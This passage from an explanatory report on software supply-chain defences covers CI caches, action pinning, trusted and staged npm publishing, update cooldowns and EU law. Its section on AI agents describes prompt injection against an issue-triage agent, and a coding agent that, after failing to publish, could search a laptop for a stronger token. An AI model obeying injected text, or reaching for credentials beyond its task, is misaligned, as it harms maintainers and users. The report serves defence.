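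The read-only cache would have stopped the attack on TanStack at its second step and blocked Khan's path through Cline. It also prevents workflows that outsiders can start from saving downloads for later runs, so GitHub suggests filling the cache from a separate workflow that runs on a push. A later setting, `cache-mode`, lets maintainers limit cache access for each job. In `datewick`, it could stop a nightly test job from writing to the cache, which would close the route that the June change left open. But it can restore write access to a risky workflow, so reviewers need to watch for changes that do this.

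Users can opt out of most of these protections, and the rules on who may start workflows take effect only once someone sets them up. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) concludes that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use the tools.

### The case for and against pinning

Pinning actions to a commit would have protected users of tj-actions and Trivy, because the attackers in both cases moved existing tags. Suppose an attacker moves the tag of `datewick`'s release-notes action for 12 hours, the longer estimate for the main Trivy action. `datewick` releases once a night, so it has a 50 per cent chance of running the malicious code. A project that calls the action every hour is certain to run it. The chance is zero for either project if it has pinned the action to a safe commit that doesn't fetch anything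 through a movable reference.

But pinning also keeps old flaws in place. If the maintainers review their pins every 90 days, a fix released at a random time reaches them after 45 days on average. With a movable tag, they would get the fix on their first run after the action's author moved the tag to it.

When GitHub made its checkout action safer and moved the older versions' tags, for example, workflows that had pinned a full hash missed the change. The newsletter Main Branch dates the change to 20 July 2026. Workflows using version 1 also missed it, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026).

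Whether malicious code or an old flaw is the greater risk depends on the job. Malicious code in `datewick`'s publish job runs alongside the npm token, while an old flaw there is hard for an outsider to exploit because outsiders can't start the job. In a workflow that anyone can start, an outsider may be able to exploit an old flaw directly. The best defence is to pin in every workflow and have Dependabot propose new hashes, so that fixes wait days instead of months. A maintainer who can't keep up with these updates should pin the release workflow first.

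GitHub released workflow lockfiles on 28 October 2026 to record the exact versions of a workflow's actions. GitHub planned for the lockfiles to include the actions that those actions call, whose versions a hash in the workflow file doesn't control.

Updating version numbers is not enough to secure workflows on old release branches. Ma and colleagues built a tool that takes a security fix from the default branch and adapts it to older ones. For 67.9 per cent of 12,000 workflow files that lacked a fix, the tool produced one that passed a new scan, compared with 49.5 per cent for a language model alone and 13.0 per cent for a simple Dependabot-style updater. The updater did worse partly because it can change a version but can't add a missing `permissions` block.

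Scanners can find many of these problems before an attacker does, but both Trivy and OpenAI's Codex workflow show that a warning helps only if someone believes it, and false alarms make that harder. A small project could first fix its dangerous triggers and then have the scanner report only problems that a pull request adds, because two volunteers can check a few new warnings a month more easily than 257 at once.

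### Leaving less to steal

A read-only workflow token would have stopped the first attack on Nx after the attacker got in, because starting the publish workflow required a token with write access to the repository. Setting minimal permissions takes very little work, though occasionally a job fails and the maintainer has to add the missing permission. But the Angular and TanStack workflows had read-only tokens, and an attacker could still use the cache to continue the attack.

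Trusted publishing leaves no stored registry token for an attacker to copy. It would have prevented the theft that led to the malicious Cline release if Cline had also deleted its old token. LiteLLM has switched to trusted publishing since its malicious releases in March 2026, as has Telnyx, a communications company whose Python package the same attackers compromised that month. GHAPPIER shows that an attacker who controls the authorised workflow can still publish.

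PyPI reported at the end of 2025 that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing and that just over 20 per cent of the year's file uploads came through it. Most uploads still relied on another credential two and a half years after trusted publishing was introduced. About 17 per cent of uploads had a signed attestation, PyPI's form of provenance. These percentages don't account for how many people use each package, so a popular package counts no more than an obscure one that releases equally often. GitHub's announcements of staged publishing and npm 12 give no adoption figures for npm.

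Adoption on npm should rise after about January 2027, when tokens that bypass 2FA will only be able to read private packages and submit releases for approval, according to GitHub. npm added support for CircleCI in April 2026, so more projects can switch without changing their CI service.

The hold on suspicious workflow runs targets attackers who plant workflows with a stolen GitHub token. A collaborator has to approve the run in a logged-in web session, so the token alone isn't enough. An attacker who has taken over the maintainer's browser might be able to approve the run. GitHub hasn't disclosed how it chooses which runs to hold or how often it stops legitimate ones. The hold stopped Gheist in public repositories but didn't stop wfx-loot.

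#### Limits on outbound traffic

Another way to prevent theft is to control which servers a runner can contact. If Codecov's customers had allowed their jobs to reach only a short list of addresses, the altered script couldn't have sent their secrets to the attacker's server. Monitoring connections without blocking them can also help. StepSecurity discovered the tj-actions attack by detecting an unusual connection.

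In July 2026, GitHub's network firewall was a technical preview that recorded outbound traffic but didn't block it. GitHub planned to add blocking later. Companies such as StepSecurity already sell tools that can block connections.

A list of allowed addresses leaves a large gap because most jobs on GitHub need to reach GitHub, where both Gheist and the first Nx malware left stolen secrets for the attacker to collect. The list also takes work to maintain, since someone has to add a new address whenever a tool moves its downloads, and releases can fail until they do. This effort is easiest to justify for release jobs, which hold the most valuable credentials and contact a fairly stable set of servers.

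### Approval before a release

In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, which holds releases in a queue until a maintainer approves them. GitHub had announced the plan in *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), after the second Shai-Hulud wave.

Staged publishing would have been very effective against the TanStack attack. If TanStack's trusted-publishing configuration had allowed only staging, npm would have rejected the direct releases. The attacker could still have staged his 84 versions, but a maintainer would have seen these unplanned releases in the queue. The same setting would have stopped GHAPPIER's attacker, unless he also had the maintainer's npm login and second factor.

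Axios is a harder case because the attackers controlled the lead maintainer's computer. An approval step might have stopped them if his second factor was on a separate phone or hardware key, but probably not if they could use it from that computer. Staged publishing also can't help when the maintainer is the attacker, as in XZ Utils.

The main drawback of having a maintainer approve each release is the time it takes. If `datewick` released a new version every night and a maintainer spent five minutes examining each one, this would take about 30 hours a year (365 × 5 ÷ 60). Two volunteers would probably start approving releases without looking. Weekly releases would take just over four hours a year, which is more realistic and gives the reviewer more reason to pay attention. An urgent fix would have to wait if no maintainer was awake.

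npm doesn't let anyone approve a staged package until its malware scan is complete. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says the scan typically takes about five minutes and can end with npm releasing the package, blocking it or holding it for manual review. It covers direct releases as well. For a brand-new package, npm also publishes a placeholder version while the real one waits, so the name becomes public before the code does.

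The 72-hour hold on changed accounts would have helped against the axios attackers only if they had changed the maintainer's email address before publishing. It also stops a real maintainer who loses her phone and uses a recovery code from publishing for three days. That delay seems reasonable for a package with millions of users, particularly if a second maintainer can still release a fix.

### Blocking code at installation

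npm was late to block install scripts. Robert found from the registry's own dates that pnpm had done so on 7 January 2025, 18 months before npm 12. Another package manager, Bun, runs scripts only for packages that the project trusts.

The block would have stopped the first Nx malware, the backdoor in axios's added dependency and the unwanted program in Cline 2.3.0, as long as users hadn't approved their install scripts. JFrog's *npm v12’s Biggest Security Change* describes another attack that the block would have interrupted. An attacker added a small package, `easy-day-js`, as a dependency of packages from Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. A day later, the attacker published a new version of `easy-day-js` with an install script that stole credentials. The version range in Mastra's packages included the new version.

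Attackers can get around a block on install scripts by putting their code in the program itself. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that did this after recording millions of downloads. The block is still useful because many installations are on machines that never run the package, including some CI jobs that hold credentials.

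It is too early to tell how npm 12 has affected the number of attacks. A month after it came out, the ChainDrop worm had infected more than 1,300 packages by Aikido's count (TechRadar, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*), but many users would still have had an older version.

### Waiting before an update

A cooldown protects users from a malicious release if someone discovers and removes it before the wait is over. Suppose `rotaboard` updates its dependencies once a day. If a malicious version is online for eight hours, the chance that the update installs it is 8/24, or about 33 per cent. With a three-day wait, the chance is zero. If the malicious version goes undetected for six weeks, the wait only delays installation from the first day to the fourth.

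Well-known attacks fall clearly on one side or the other:

| Malicious release | Time before removal or discovery | Does a three-day wait avoid it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GHAPPIER's working release | 36 minutes | Yes |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| axios | Just under 3 hours | Yes |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Yes |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | Yes |
| XZ Utils, first release with the backdoor | About 5 weeks | No |
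| flatmap-stream | About 6 weeks | No |
| MALFEX, a group of eight npm packages | Up to 3 years | No |

A one-day wait would have given the same result in every row. The extra two days are a safety margin for less popular packages, which fewer people watch, and for attacks that begin on a Friday night.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* uses the chalk and debug attack as its main example, in which an attacker used a fake page to steal one maintainer's login and altered packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. GitHub also cites a review of 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026 and says a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. It doesn't say how many of the 21 were short-lived, so this isn't evidence that a cooldown stops most attacks. GitHub says a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised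 build system. This is too pessimistic about compromised build systems, since TanStack's malicious releases came out of its build system and an outsider reported them within about 20 minutes.

The post also mentions more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. Many of these advisories were probably for new packages with misleading names. Dependabot's cooldown doesn't help with those packages, because Dependabot updates only packages that a project already uses.

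Dependabot added an option to wait before proposing newly released versions in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025), and made the wait the default a year later. The wait delays only Dependabot's pull requests, so a developer who runs `npm install` without a lockfile can still get a version that is ten minutes old. pnpm 11 applies a 24-hour wait to every installation by default. npm has had a similar setting since February 2026, but it is off by default.

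#### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

The main objection to cooldowns is that users who install a release immediately are often the ones who discover that something is wrong. If everyone waited three days, the attack might begin three days later.

Registry scanners and security companies do most of the early detection, and they check new releases without waiting. Socket flagged axios's malicious dependency after six minutes. After Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI, Anthropic concluded that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies. npm now also scans every release before anyone can install it.

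This reply is mostly right for malware that resembles earlier malware, but weaker for malicious code that activates only in a particular environment, as flatmap-stream did in Copay's build. A developer found the XZ backdoor while running real software, and StepSecurity and CrowdStrike discovered altered actions because their customers' jobs were running them. If nobody used a new release for three days, there would be no warnings of this kind during those days.

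Scanners also miss malicious packages. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes scanning before publication but says GitHub's existing technology let hundreds of malicious packages stay published each day. The first of the eight packages in the MALFEX campaign appeared in August 2023, more than three years before Arghire (2026) reported on the campaign in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) adds that some of the threats had no advisory, so tools that relied on advisories would have missed them.

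In practice, many projects have no cooldown, and the rest use cooldowns of different lengths. Large companies could reduce the problem further by running new releases in isolated test environments during the cooldown.

#### The cost of delayed fixes

A cooldown also delays good releases. Dependabot still opens security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). This works only if the repository has security updates turned on, along with the alerts and dependency list they rely on. It also requires a security advisory, which maintainers sometimes don't publish when they fix a flaw.

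If ten of `rotaboard`'s updates in a year contain unannounced security fixes, a three-day wait adds three days of exposure to each flaw, or 30 days in total. The wait would matter only if an attacker noticed one of the flaws and exploited it within those three days. A malicious release, by contrast, can start doing damage during installation. The wait therefore seems worthwhile for most projects, as long as someone can override it in an emergency. npm 12 warns the user when its minimum age blocks a known security fix, and lets a project exempt particular packages.

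### Permissions for AI agents

Few of these defaults protect `datewick`'s issue sorter from prompt injection. The block on `pull_request_target` doesn't apply to issues, and the read-only cache limits only one of the things an injected command could do. The maintainers need to redesign the workflow so that a successful injection achieves very little. They could split it in two:

1. The first job gives the issue to the agent. The agent can read the repository but has no shell and can't write anything. The job's only secret is the language model key, which has a low spending limit.
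2. The agent returns the name of a label.
3. The second job doesn't use AI. It checks that the name is on a fixed list and then adds the label, using a token that can write to issues.

An outsider could still get the wrong label applied or waste some of the model budget. The maintainers would have to drop the agent's written replies or replace them with standard text, because free text would let an outsider post anything from the project's account.

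A stricter rule is that a job that reads public text should hold no secrets. This has been difficult to follow because an agent needs a credential to use its model. GitHub's Copilot CLI can now run in a workflow with the built-in workflow token instead of a stored personal access token. This is safer because the workflow token expires when the job ends, but its permissions still have to be narrow.

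A coding agent on a maintainer's laptop should have its own GitHub credential, limited to `datewick` and unable to push to the default branch. It should also run in a container or under a separate user account that has no npm login, cloud keys or browser sessions, so that if it fails to publish a release, it can't search the laptop for a token with more access. Publishing should stay with the release workflow and the person who approves the result.

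The maintainers should also require a human review whenever an agent changes certain files:

- Workflow files, and any scripts they call
- `.npmrc`, `package.json` and the lockfile
- Release scripts and settings that control publishing

GitHub can require approval from named people for particular files. This adds little work for workflow files, since only about one in 14 of the agent pull requests in Ghaleb's data changed a CI file. Changes to `package.json` are more common but often short. The reviewer should look for lines that turn off a default, such as `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, write access to the cache or blanket approval of install scripts.

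GitHub's rules on who can start workflows can list Copilot separately, so that an agent can write code but not run CI on it. The 2026 roadmap gives a related example in which only maintainers can start a release workflow manually, even if others can write to the repository.

#### What the vendors set by default

When GitHub launched Copilot's coding agent in May 2025, the agent could push only to branches it had created, and its pull requests ran no workflows until a person approved them. The person who assigned the task couldn't provide the project's required review. Another GitHub system, for running agents in workflows, became generally available on 28 October 2026. It gives the agent read-only access by default and has a separate job carry out permitted changes, much like the split version of the issue sorter.

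Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub actions for running their agents respond by default only to people with write access to the repository. Cline had overridden this default so that its agent would respond to anyone. On a developer's own computer, Claude Code originally asked before it edited files or ran most commands, and Codex worked in a sandbox with no internet access. Users can relax these settings and often have reason to, because an agent that can't install packages or has to ask about every command is slow to work with.

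The defaults are therefore fairly cautious, but they are designed for agents that work for trusted people. An agent that answers the public needs an exception to at least one default, and the maintainers then have to supply the missing protection themselves.

### Official guidance and law

Most official guidance on CI is voluntary. In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency recommended replacing long-lived credentials, limiting permissions and having two people review code changes. After the first Shai-Hulud attack, CISA advised organisations to pin npm packages to versions released before the attack, replace developers' credentials, watch for unusual outbound connections and use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication.

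The US standards agency NIST publishes a general framework for secure software development and a guide to supply-chain security in CI pipelines. The framework recommends protecting build environments, checking third-party components and keeping provenance records. Companies that sold software to the federal government had to declare that they followed parts of the framework, until the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement in January 2026. Each agency now decides what to require.

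OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists ten main risks in CI systems, including weak access controls, poor handling of credentials and workflows that run an attacker's commands. Its 2025 list of the most serious risks to web applications ranks software supply-chain failures third. Neither list is binding, but companies often use both in audits and contracts.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. These include incidents that could put malicious code into a product, so a compromised release pipeline would count. The same deadlines apply to flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting.

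Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide security updates and take care when choosing third-party components, including open-source ones. They will also have to report any flaw they find in a component to its maintainer. The Act doesn't prescribe pinning, cooldowns or any particular way to publish a package.

`datewick`'s maintainers are volunteers who don't sell their library, so the Act doesn't treat them as manufacturers. A company that sold `rotaboard` in the EU would be responsible for its whole product, including `datewick`. It would also have to keep a list of the product's components, but the Act only requires the list to include direct dependencies. A manufacturer whose product contains `datewick` three levels down could therefore leave it out.
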